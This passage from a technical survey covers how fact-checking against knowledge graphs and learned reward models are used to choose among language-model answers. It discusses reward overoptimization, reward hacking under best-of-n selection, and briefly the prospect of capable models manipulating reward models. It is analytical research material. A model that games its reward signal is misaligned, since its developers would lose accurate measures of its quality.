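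Unlike a reranker, KGR can produce an answer that none of the candidates contained. But rewriting can introduce new errors, as the first correction did, so the system then has to check the new text.

KGR's results come from 50 questions per dataset, so one question changes accuracy by about two percentage points. On Mintaka, ChatGPT's exact-match accuracy rose from 42.9% to 53.1% with KGR, but asking it to reason step by step without a graph also gave 53.1%. On simple questions the gain was much larger, from 22.0% to 58.0%, but looking up facts about the question before ChatGPT answered gave 54.0%, so most of the benefit again came from putting the facts into the model's input.

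Guan and colleagues traced most of KGR's errors to entity detection and the selection of triples. In their test on Mintaka, the language model found 60% of the relevant entities, and only 45% of those it picked were relevant. It often picked common words such as "films" or "apple", which brought in many useless triples.

The model that compares claims with triples can also be unreliable. *KG-Guard* (2026) trains a separate detector on the retrieved part of the graph to find wrong answers. In one test, with the 100 triples closest in meaning to each question retrieved, the detector beat all the language-model judges, one of which did worse than random guessing.

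### From checking answers to choosing among them

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a system that checks medical answers claim by claim. FAITH uses GPT-4o to extract the claims, then looks them up in UMLS, a medical database with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. It finds the shortest path between the two entries in each claim and gives the claim a score from −1 to 1, then averages these scores over the answer.

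As in Wikidata, a short path can record the wrong relation. For example, it may link a drug to a disease because the drug is dangerous for people with that disease, when the claim is that the drug treats it. FAITH therefore also compares the meaning of the claim's relation with the relations on the path, and gives less credit to paths that run through very general concepts.

Zhou and colleagues asked 20 clinicians in the UK to grade answers to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores correlated at 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, higher than any other automatic measure in the comparison. For each answer they considered less than fully factual, the clinicians also marked the worst claim. In 83.6% of those answers, that claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. This is useful for directing a human reviewer, but many short answers contain only slightly more than five claims.

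They then used FAITH as a filter, withholding the GPT-4o answers with the lowest scores, from the bottom 5% up to the bottom half. Accuracy among the remaining answers rose, and by more than when they withheld answers based on the model's own uncertainty. This supports using the score to decide when to decline to answer, but not necessarily to choose among several answers to the same question, because a score can be low on hard questions and high on easy ones without distinguishing right from wrong answers to any one question.

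*CausalOdyssey* (2026) comes closer to reranking, but its candidates are diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, not conversational replies. A language model scores each of 30 diagnoses from 0 to 100, and a diagnosis gets a bonus if the biological pathway the model cites for it connects properly in the graph. A later step labels the top diagnosis "confirm", "flag" or "refute". Among 1,108 patients, the labels were 57.6% confirm, 29.8% flag and 12.6% refute. The labels don't change the ranking, so the refuted diagnosis stayed at the top for about 140 patients.

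In one version of *R2-KG* (2025), a language model searches the graph several times, for example with the question reworded, and the system accepts an answer only if all attempts agree. This filters answers but does not help choose among them when the attempts differ.

### The scoring rule can decide the winner

Once a checker has labelled the claims, it needs a rule for turning the labels into a score. Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the graph contains little beyond her occupation, birthplace, place of death, husband and prizes.

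| Reply | Text | Supported | Contradicted | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She was born in Warsaw, married Pierre Curie, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and died in Paris. | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | She was born in Warsaw and won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. She once worked as a governess, learned to drive during the First World War, and left notebooks that are still radioactive. | 2 | 0 | 3 |
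| C | She was a physicist. | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Curie died in Passy, in the French Alps, so reply A contains one error. All three absent claims in reply B are true. Three simple rules choose three different replies:

| Rule | A | B | C | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 80% | 40% | 100% | C |
| Supported minus contradicted | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Supported minus three times contradicted | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |

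Every row has the same labels, so better entity linking or a more complete comparison of claims with triples would not determine which rule to use. The developer has to decide how many true claims offset one false one. If each contradicted claim subtracts w points, A scores 4 − w and B scores 2, so A ranks higher when w is below 2 and B ranks higher when w is above 2.

*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its confidence in each new triple before adding it to a graph. The system adds 0.15 if existing triples support the new one, subtracts 0.3 if they contradict it, and makes no change if they do neither. These weights make w exactly 2, so replies A and B about Curie tie at 0.30.

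No single weight suits every conversation. A wrong place of death matters little to most people who ask about Curie, while one wrong dose in a medical reply could outweigh any number of correct statements about the drug. All the rules in the table treat these two errors as equally serious.

### Saying little, or saying the same thing often

The share rule favours short replies because each extra claim might fail the check. Reply C gets a perfect score even though it tells the user almost nothing. FAITH's average has a similar weakness, since an answer with one strongly supported claim can outscore a detailed answer that includes a few weaker ones.

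Drawing more candidates makes this worse, so the share rule leads to reward overoptimization even though every label is correct. If one reply in ten from the base model consists of a single safe claim, a pool of 4 has a 34% chance of containing at least one such reply. The chance rises to 81% for a pool of 16 and 99.9% for a pool of 64. A system that uses the share rule would then release a perfect-scoring reply almost every time, and many of those replies would be of little use.

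Counting supported claims rewards padding. A reply can gain points by saying both that Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw was her birthplace. One version of *MedScore* (2025), a method for scoring medical answers, removes claims that repeat others before counting, along with extracted claims that don't match the original sentence.

Even with duplicates removed, trivial facts can raise a reply's share of supported claims. Five more supported claims would raise reply A's share from 80% to 90%, though it would still contain the same error. A developer could compare only replies with similar numbers of claims, or score completeness separately, but both options require some judgment of how much the user wanted to know.

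### Absent claims are often true

Reply B loses under the share rule because the rule counts a claim missing from the graph as a failure. That makes sense only if the graph holds nearly every true fact the base model might mention. How often a missing claim is true depends on how much the graph covers.

Suppose a base model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. The graph supports half of the true claims and contradicts 30% of the false ones. That leaves 40 true claims and 14 false ones absent from the graph, so an absent claim is true 74% of the time. If the graph instead supported 95% of the true claims, only 4 true claims would be absent, still with 14 false ones, and an absent claim would be true 22% of the time.

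The penalty for a claim that is missing from the graph should vary by subject, because a graph covers some subjects better than others. It may include the directors of almost all major films but very little about what people did before they were famous. A single penalty would favour replies about well-covered subjects and count against replies about recent events and obscure people, even when the base model was right.

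Leaving absent claims out of the score also has a drawback, because an answer could get a perfect score with one well-known fact and a page of claims that can't be checked. FAITH excludes claims with entities that it can't match to the database and calls them unverifiable. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a conservative choice, since the system then scores only what it has grounds to judge. But if a checker left out all of reply B's absent claims, B would have two supported claims out of two and tie with C at 100%, even if the absent claims were made up.

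*FactSelfCheck* (2025) turns an answer and several more answers from the same model into triples, then scores each fact in the first answer against the others. It doesn't need an outside database, so it avoids the problem of gaps in one. But it measures only consistency, so a mistake that the base model makes every time will look well supported.

A system can also show the label to the user, so that reply B appears with a note that three of its claims are unchecked. Or it can delete claims until it meets an error target. This requires more than a lookup, because someone has to measure how often the remaining claims are wrong.

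### When the graph itself is wrong

A graph can also contain false triples. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such errors with OKGQA, a set of open-ended questions that language models answer with help from DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. The experiments put the graph into the model's input to ground its answers, and did not use it to check them afterwards.

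Giving GPT-4o a relevant subgraph from an intact knowledge graph raised its FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, from 55.34% to 75.33%. Shorter answers can raise this share, but they probably don't explain the gain, because a language model's ratings of how thoroughly the answers covered the question also rose, from 65.41% to 76.63%.

Sui and colleagues then damaged the graph by swapping the relations of two triples, replacing a relation with a similar but wrong one, connecting an entry to the wrong neighbour, or deleting a triple. They varied the share of triples affected and compared giving the model the graph as separate triples, as paths and as a connected subgraph.

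Subgraphs held up best as the damage increased. Separate triples and paths did better than step-by-step reasoning without a graph until about half of the graph was damaged, and then did worse. Replacing relations with similar ones did more harm, and the advantage lasted only until about 40% of the graph was damaged. Sui and colleagues argue that Wikidata is unlikely to contain that many errors, because its editors keep correcting it.

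That result can't be carried over to a checker. A model that receives a false triple as input may ignore it, because it also has its own knowledge and the other triples, but a checker that looks up a fact relies on whatever triple it finds. If 5% of the relevant triples have the wrong value, a reply with five true claims about single-valued relations has a 23% chance of at least one false contradiction. At 10%, the chance is 41%. A rule that penalizes contradictions heavily would reject many good replies even with far fewer than half the graph's triples wrong.

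Zhou and colleagues tested how damage to a checker's knowledge graph affects performance. In separate tests on UMLS, they removed 20% of the links, removed 20% of the entries, and added 20% more links at random. Performance fell when they removed entries or added false links. They don't name missing links as a cause of the decline, perhaps because a path search can often go around a missing link.

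Random damage may also be easier to tolerate than the errors in a real database, where one mistaken source can produce many false triples of the same kind. If the base model also learned from that source, its false claims will match the graph's false triples, and the checker will mark those claims as supported.

### What a lookup cannot judge

A complete and correct graph would still leave out much of what makes a reply good. One of RHO's failures came after a recommendation of *The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt*. The person in the original conversation accepted the suggestion. RHO instead wrote that the book "has genre Autobiography" and asked about other autobiographies. The reply repeats its triple almost word for word, so a lookup would mark it as supported, but it ignores what the other speaker had just said. (The book is a biography by Edmund Morris, so the triple was wrong too.)

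Omissions are harder to detect because there is no claim to look up. A reply can list three correct uses of a drug and leave out that it is dangerous during pregnancy. The graph may contain the warning, but detecting the omission would also require working out that this user needed it. Rewarding replies for covering more triples, as RHO's reranker does, only helps if someone has already chosen the right triples.

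Advice is similarly hard to check against a graph. A graph can confirm that chest pain is a symptom of a heart attack, but not that a particular person should call an ambulance now instead of waiting until morning. That depends on their other symptoms, their history and how much risk is acceptable. An answer can also be accurate and still be bad for the patient. Zhou and colleagues had their clinicians rate relevance and potential harm separately from factuality for this sort of reason.

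Tone doesn't appear in the triples either. Two replies can state the same diagnosis, one kindly and one with contempt, and get the same score. Ji and colleagues warn that their system may produce offensive language picked up from the base model or the training conversations, and they recommend a separate screening step before deployment.

A lookup also doesn't reveal why someone is asking. If a user asks which two common medicines are fatal together, a graph of drug interactions could support every claim in the reply, whether the user is a pharmacist or someone planning a poisoning.

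## Web-search answers and summaries chosen by a learned reward model

When people choose between two answers, they weigh whether each is useful, well organised and suited to the person who asked. A reward model trained on those choices can learn something about these qualities, which a knowledge graph can't show. But its scores only estimate what people would choose, and best-of-n releases the candidate with the highest estimate. Researchers at OpenAI measured the effect of selecting answers this way, first with human judges and then in a large simulation.

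### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Training a reward model means minimising a quantity called the pairwise loss. For one human comparison it is:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Here P is the Bradley–Terry–Luce probability from the formula given earlier. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In the Canberra example, the reward model gave the wrong answer (Sydney) a score of 2.3 and the full correct answer (Canberra) a score of 1.9. If an annotator prefers the Canberra answer, the loss is 0.91. Training then raises Canberra's score relative to Sydney's, and once Canberra leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13.

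The push from each comparison is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which falls from 60% to 12% in this example. Pairs that the model already orders confidently and correctly therefore hardly change it.

A comparison records which answer an annotator preferred, but not why. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, mentions that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer, perhaps for the correct name, the full sentences or the caveat. A reward model needs many other comparisons to distinguish these possible reasons, and it may learn to reward all three features.

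### Early uses

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a reward model. Their best-known results come from reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model's scores to retrain the base model. They also tested selecting a summary from pools of up to 2,048 candidates, using either a reward model or ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. When they selected by ROUGE, quality as judged by people peaked with fewer candidates than when they selected by a reward model, and the peak was much lower.

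On pairs of summaries from one base model, the larger reward model agreed with individual annotators 71% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another. It was still biased towards longer summaries. When people edited summaries to improve them, the model preferred the new version 89% of the time if it was longer than the original but only 66% if it was shorter. Human judges preferred the longer versions 89% of the time and the shorter ones 76%.

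More strangely, the smaller reward model usually preferred a good summary with "What should I do?" added at the end to the same summary without it. The posts came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Average accuracy doesn't reveal biases like these, but they affect selection, because a candidate with the needless question has an advantage whenever it appears in the pool.

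In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied reranking to longer answers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write an answer with references, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. Most questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question, browsing separately for each answer, and released the one with the highest reward-model score.

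| What people compared with the best-of-64 answers | How often they preferred best-of-64 |
|---|---|
| Answers by people using the same browser | 56% |
| The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Single answers from the same model | 68% |

Only the last row isolates the effect of selection. The reward model would score its own choices higher in about 98% of those comparisons. People also preferred the selected answers, but much less often, partly because people disagree with one another. Some of the gain may also come from browsing, since 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model produced answers that people preferred to the original model's only 58% of the time.

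The selected answers could still be false. Asked in testing whether people who dream of something and make a wish will succeed, the best-of-64 system answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards references that annotators find convincing, even when those references present the evidence unfairly.

### A large reward model in place of people

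Human judgments are too expensive for measuring quality across thousands of candidates per prompt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counts as true quality by definition. The experiment had four steps:

1. A base model wrote pairs of answers, and the judge marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
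2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.
3. The base model wrote many answers to new prompts, and a small reward model picked the best of n, for n up to 60,000.
4. The judge scored the picks.

They could reuse one large pool of answers to estimate results for all smaller values of n, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. With five answers and n = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score wins four of them, and the rest, in order of score, win three, two, one and none. Averaging the judge's scores, weighted by these wins, gives the expected result for best-of-2.

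The results fitted a simple law:

true quality = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which can be calculated from n with the formula given earlier, and a and b depend on the reward model. A quality of 0 is the average for the base model, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then extended the test to n = 60,000 and found that the form predicted the new results well.

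The curve's slope is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If, for example, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats. For large n the divergence is close to log n − 1, so log n is about 5 and n is about 147.

| Candidates | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
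| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Sixteen candidates give 90% of the best possible gain, and 60,000 give about the same gain as four. Quality would return to the base model's average only at d = 4, which takes about 24 million candidates. With these values, a developer who stops at 16 or 64 candidates loses very little by not knowing where quality peaks, and one who goes far past the peak mostly wastes computing power. With a worse reward model, quality would peak earlier and decline more steeply.

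### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked at a larger n. The increase can be large because d grows slowly with n. In the example, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the best quality from 0.80 to 1.07 and moves the peak from 147 candidates to about 3,300.

More training data also helped. After training on 2,000 comparisons, one reward model had a loss of 0.686 on new pairs, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by scoring all answers equally. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

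A larger base model gained less from selection, as in the Wikidata experiments, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between the proxy score and the judge's score was also nearly the same, so starting with better answers didn't reduce overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of those answers is relevant to a given prompt, the data contain evidence about only 2pM of its possible answers. Under the assumption that true quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they prove that

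gain ≤ s√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence. The limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, including a perfect analysis of them.

The test used a judge with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gains were roughly proportional to the square root of min(K, log M), with an R² of 97% to 99%, and the pattern held when the labels contained random errors.

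The two terms inside the minimum are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). For best-of-n, the number of candidates worth drawing therefore grows roughly in proportion to the data. If p is one in a thousand, the terms are equal at about 165 candidates for 30,000 comparisons and about 1,630 candidates for 300,000. This tenfold increase in data raises the limit on the gain by only 25%. Beyond the number of candidates at which the terms are equal, the limit stays constant, so it can't be used to predict how far quality will fall if a developer keeps adding candidates.

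### What a simulated judge leaves out

The judge in the experiment by Gao and colleagues can itself be wrong. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a reward model with 12 million parameters picked these answers:

| Candidates | Released answer | Proxy score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something with holes for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
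| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The experiment counts the last pick, the pothole, as the best answer because the judge scored it higher than the usual answer, a sponge. The law measures the distance between two reward models, not the distance between the judge and what people want.

That could make the curves too optimistic. Gao and colleagues note that reward models' scores correlate substantially with one another. When a proxy shares one of the judge's mistakes, the mistake is counted as quality. The judge was also perfectly consistent, whereas the researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. The base models were too weak to work out how to manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable models might do so, and advise caution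 about extending the law to them.

### The winner's curse

Overestimation happens even when a reward model has no bias. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that both have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 could mean a quality of 3 and no noise, a quality of 0 and a noise of 3, or anything in between. Because the two have the same distribution, the expected split is even. The general formula, which Gao and colleagues prove, is

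expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

when both averages are 0. With 16 candidates, the highest score averages 2.50, so the released answer has an average quality of 1.25, and the other half of its apparent advantage is luck. A perfect checker would achieve 1.77. The ratio of 1.25 to 1.77 is 0.71, which is the correlation between score and quality, as the rule of thumb from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* predicts.

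In this model, the score overstates the released answer's quality, but that quality keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that this can't be the only kind of error behind the decline they measured. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even past the point where it helps.

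### Rare but very large errors

Quality can also fall when errors are heavy-tailed, a case that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible.

When a system accepts only answers that score above a threshold, and the scoring errors are independent of quality, the effect of raising the threshold depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted answers back to the base model's average. Almost every accepted answer then passes because of a huge error and is no better than a random one. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, average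 quality instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Best-of-n has a similar problem because drawing more candidates raises the score needed to win. Suppose the noise is normal as before, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds a huge bonus of widely varying size.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool has a faulty score | Average quality, normal noise | Average quality with the fault |
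|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2.6 | 0.0 |

With 16 candidates the fault is almost invisible, so a developer who tested only small pools might miss it. With 64, the average still looks good, but about 6% of prompts already get an answer that won because of the fault.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a public test for such models. They used one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for text with an extreme score, but the highest-scoring text they found was only 1.9 points above the average and had a probability of about e^−1340 under Llama 2. Best-of-n selection can make an answer at most n times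 as likely as it was before, so in practice it would never release that text.

These results are reassuring, but a fault that affects one answer in 100,000 would probably not appear in 16,000 samples. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their guarantee for light-tailed errors requires the errors to be independent of quality, which seems untrue in practice. The length bias in the summarization project is a likely example, because length affects both how much a summary covers and how high it scores.

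### Using several reward models

If one reward model makes a large error, others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests three ways to combine their scores, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A system can use the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty that grows with the variance among the scores.

In this invented version of the Canberra example, three reward models score the answers about Sydney and Canberra. The penalty is 0.1 times the variance.

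| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.9, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Sydney, if one model has a fault | 6.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Sydney, if all three share a bias | 2.3, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

When only one model is faulty, the mean still picks Sydney because that model's error is so large, but the other two methods pick Canberra. Using the lowest score protects against a wrong answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it, but a single model that underrates a good answer can eliminate it.

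None of the methods helps when all three models share a bias. Their scores are then so close that the penalty is almost zero, and the system releases the answer about Sydney. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share biases, because they are all trained on the same accidental patterns in people's choices.

The summarization project gives some evidence of this. Its two main reward models agreed with individual annotators 66% and 71% of the time. They agreed with each other 79% of the time, compared with the roughly 57% expected if their disagreements with the annotators had been independent. Some of that excess probably reflects the annotators' own mistakes rather than errors the models share.

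Averaging reward models also helps less when they share errors. In the earlier example with equal normal variances, half of the released answer's apparent advantage was real. Averaging five reward models with entirely separate errors would raise that share to 83%. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging five would raise it to only 63%, and adding more models could not raise it above 67%.

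Each additional reward model in an ensemble also has to score every candidate. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate a reward model's uncertainty with less memory and computing power than an ensemble needs.

### Predicting selection from a test score

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers, but a model that does well on pairs can do much worse at picking the best answer from a large pool. Suppose a reward model prefers a good answer to a bad one 95% of the time, with normally distributed noise in every score. If the pool contains one good answer and three equally bad ones, the good answer comes first about 88% of the time. With 63 bad ones, it comes first only about half the time, because a larger pool makes it more likely that some bad answer will score higher than the good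 one by chance.

The pairs in a test may also be easier than the choices a deployed system faces. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with annotators 71% of the time on summaries from a small base model, but only 62% of the time on summaries from a better model they had already trained with human feedback. The annotators' agreement with one another also fell, from 69% to 60%, so the better summaries were probably harder to tell apart.

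A reward model's test results carry some information about how well it selects answers. Gao and colleagues expected reward models with equal loss on new pairs to do equally well at selection, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. Nakano and colleagues had more success scoring the selected answers with another reward model, trained on separate comparisons. Its scores predicted people's preferences well for best-of-n. This method tests selection more directly because it measures the answers the system would release, but it can't detect errors that both reward models share.

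Where the right answers are known, a developer can avoid this problem by checking the released answers against them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates.

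## School mathematics answers chosen by a general-purpose reward model

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, is a common test of overoptimization because the right answers are known. The base model writes out its working, and its answer counts as right if the final number is correct. Each answer's true quality is therefore 1 or 0, and the average is accuracy.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K and a checker trained on a base model's solutions to predict whether each final number was right. Several later studies of overoptimization instead use OASST, a general-purpose reward model with 1.4 billion parameters from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected people's rankings of chat replies. Such a model may have learned to favour clear and complete working, which can still contain arithmetic mistakes.

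### Accuracy falls while the score rises

Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers from three small base models to each of the 1,319 test problems. They used each of two reward models to choose among the same answers. The second reward model, from the Skywork series, has 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when the number of candidates increased from 1 to 256.

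| Base model | Chosen by OASST | Chosen by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

With OASST, the average score of the released answers rose with n for all three base models, but accuracy did not rise consistently. Gemma's accuracy gain over a single answer reached at least 4.84 points at some n below 256, then fell to 4.23 points at 256. Llama gained at least 0.33 points but ended below its single-answer accuracy. For Qwen, the strongest of the three, selection by OASST never improved on the accuracy of a single answer.

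Both columns used the same candidates, so the 19-point difference for Gemma comes entirely from the checker. Gemma's pools contained many correct answers that OASST did not select.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested many more candidates, up to 8,192 per problem, by resampling from about 20,000 stored answers. With OASST as the checker, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell. At 8,192 candidates, all four base models in their comparison were less accurate than with a single answer, by between 3% (Phi-3-Small) and 12% (Mistral 7B). These percentages are relative, so a 12% fall would take a model from 50% accuracy to about 44%.

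The size of the drop varies a lot between studies. Yu and colleagues found the drop of almost 8 points with Llama-3.2-3B and OASST, the same pairing for which Schweisthal and colleagues measured a loss of only half a point. Yu and colleagues measured from the peak and went to 512 candidates, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Differences in prompts and sampling settings may explain the rest, so a developer can't treat either figure as a fixed property of the two models.

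### How selection magnifies a small average error

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection rule can perform with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error, which is the squared difference between its score and an answer's true quality, averaged over the answers the base model normally writes.

Very different errors can produce the same average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.1, which would never put a wrong answer above a right one when true quality is 0 or 1. It could also mean that 99% of the scores are perfect and 1% of the answers are wrong but score 1. In a large pool, those answers have the same effect as the rare scoring faults described earlier.

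The other quantity in the theory describes the base model. Imagine a comparator, a better model whose answers the developer would like to match. The coverage coefficient is the average, over the comparator's answers, of

probability under the comparator / probability under the base model

A low coefficient means the base model already writes the comparator's answers fairly often. Suppose the base model is right once in 16 tries, and the comparator writes only the right answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Every right answer is then 16 times as likely under the comparator, so the coefficient is 16.

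Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, and any coverage coefficient C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case in which the rule falls short of the comparator by at least

loss ≥ ¼ √(C × mean squared error)

With a coefficient of 16 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at least 0.1, or a tenth of the scale. More computing power can't remove this loss, because the scores don't contain the missing information. But this is a worst case, and a given reward model may do much better on some sets of problems.

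The danger of a large n follows from a short argument. If a selection method makes an answer k times as likely, it also gives the error on that answer k times as much weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the released answers is at most √(K × mean squared error), where K is the coverage coefficient of the released answers themselves. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so K is at most n. For a mean squared error of 0.01, that gives these limits:

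| Candidates | Limit on the average error of released answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 |

At 100 candidates the limit covers the whole scale and no longer rules anything out.

Their guarantee for best-of-n combines this risk with the benefit of a larger pool. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, e for the square root of the mean squared error, and constant factors left out, it is

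loss ≤ C log(1/e)/n + √(n × e²)

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the pool becomes more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term grows without limit, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the real loss grows in the same way. A developer therefore has to pick an n that balances the two terms. Even with the best n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the cube root of the reward model's mean squared error, while the lower bound shrinks with its square root. Cutting that error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the guaranteed loss by a factor of about 10 and the lower bound by a factor of about 32.

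The formula is more useful for seeing these trends than for choosing n. For a coefficient of 16 and an error of 0.01, its smallest value is about 1.35, more than the largest possible loss, even if the missing constants are all 1.

Best-of-n does better when the comparator never writes answers that are extremely rare under the base model. Suppose a comparator matches the base model almost exactly, but one time in 1,000 it writes an answer that the base model writes once in a million. The average ratio is only about 2, but the largest is 1,000. Huang and colleagues show that a well-chosen n is close to optimal if the largest ratio is about as small as the average. This holds in the GSM8K example above, where every right answer is 16 times as likely under the comparator as under the base model. By their theory, well-tuned best-of-n should therefore do well on problems with right-or-wrong answers,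 and it did in their experiments.

### A theorem about the turning point

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the shape of the whole curve. Their main theorem has the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It requires a method with one adjustable setting, such as n, that shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers in a regular way:

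- For any two answers, raising the setting increases the probability of the higher-scoring one relative to the other.
- At every setting, the relative change in an answer's probability is greater the higher the answer scores.

Best-of-n meets both conditions if no two answers have the same score. It multiplies the base model's odds of an answer at rank 0.9 against one at rank 0.5 by 1.8^(n−1), according to the density formula given earlier. The theorem implies that average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once.

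That leaves four possibilities: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Khalaf and colleagues define only the second as reward hacking, so the theorem proves less than the title suggests. Three of the four patterns seem to occur on GSM8K. Gemma and Llama rose and then fell with OASST, and Qwen did best with no selection. With Skywork, none of the smaller values of n chosen by Schweisthal and colleagues' selection rules beat 256 candidates for any base model, which is consistent with steady improvement up to 256.

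The theorem needs a further condition. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but under best-of-n the true reward can switch between rising and falling more than once as n grows. Suppose answers depend on their rank by score as follows.

| Rank by score | Answers |
|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | Wrong |
| 50% to 90% | Right |
| 90% to 99.9% | Wrong |
| Top 0.1% | Right |

With n candidates, the released answer is right with probability 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n. That is 40% for one candidate, 61% for 3, 6% for 64 and 63% for 1,000, so accuracy rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the rank increases. Most reward models may meet this condition, but a developer who searches for a peak by raising n until accuracy drops is assuming that theirs does.

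### Softer selection

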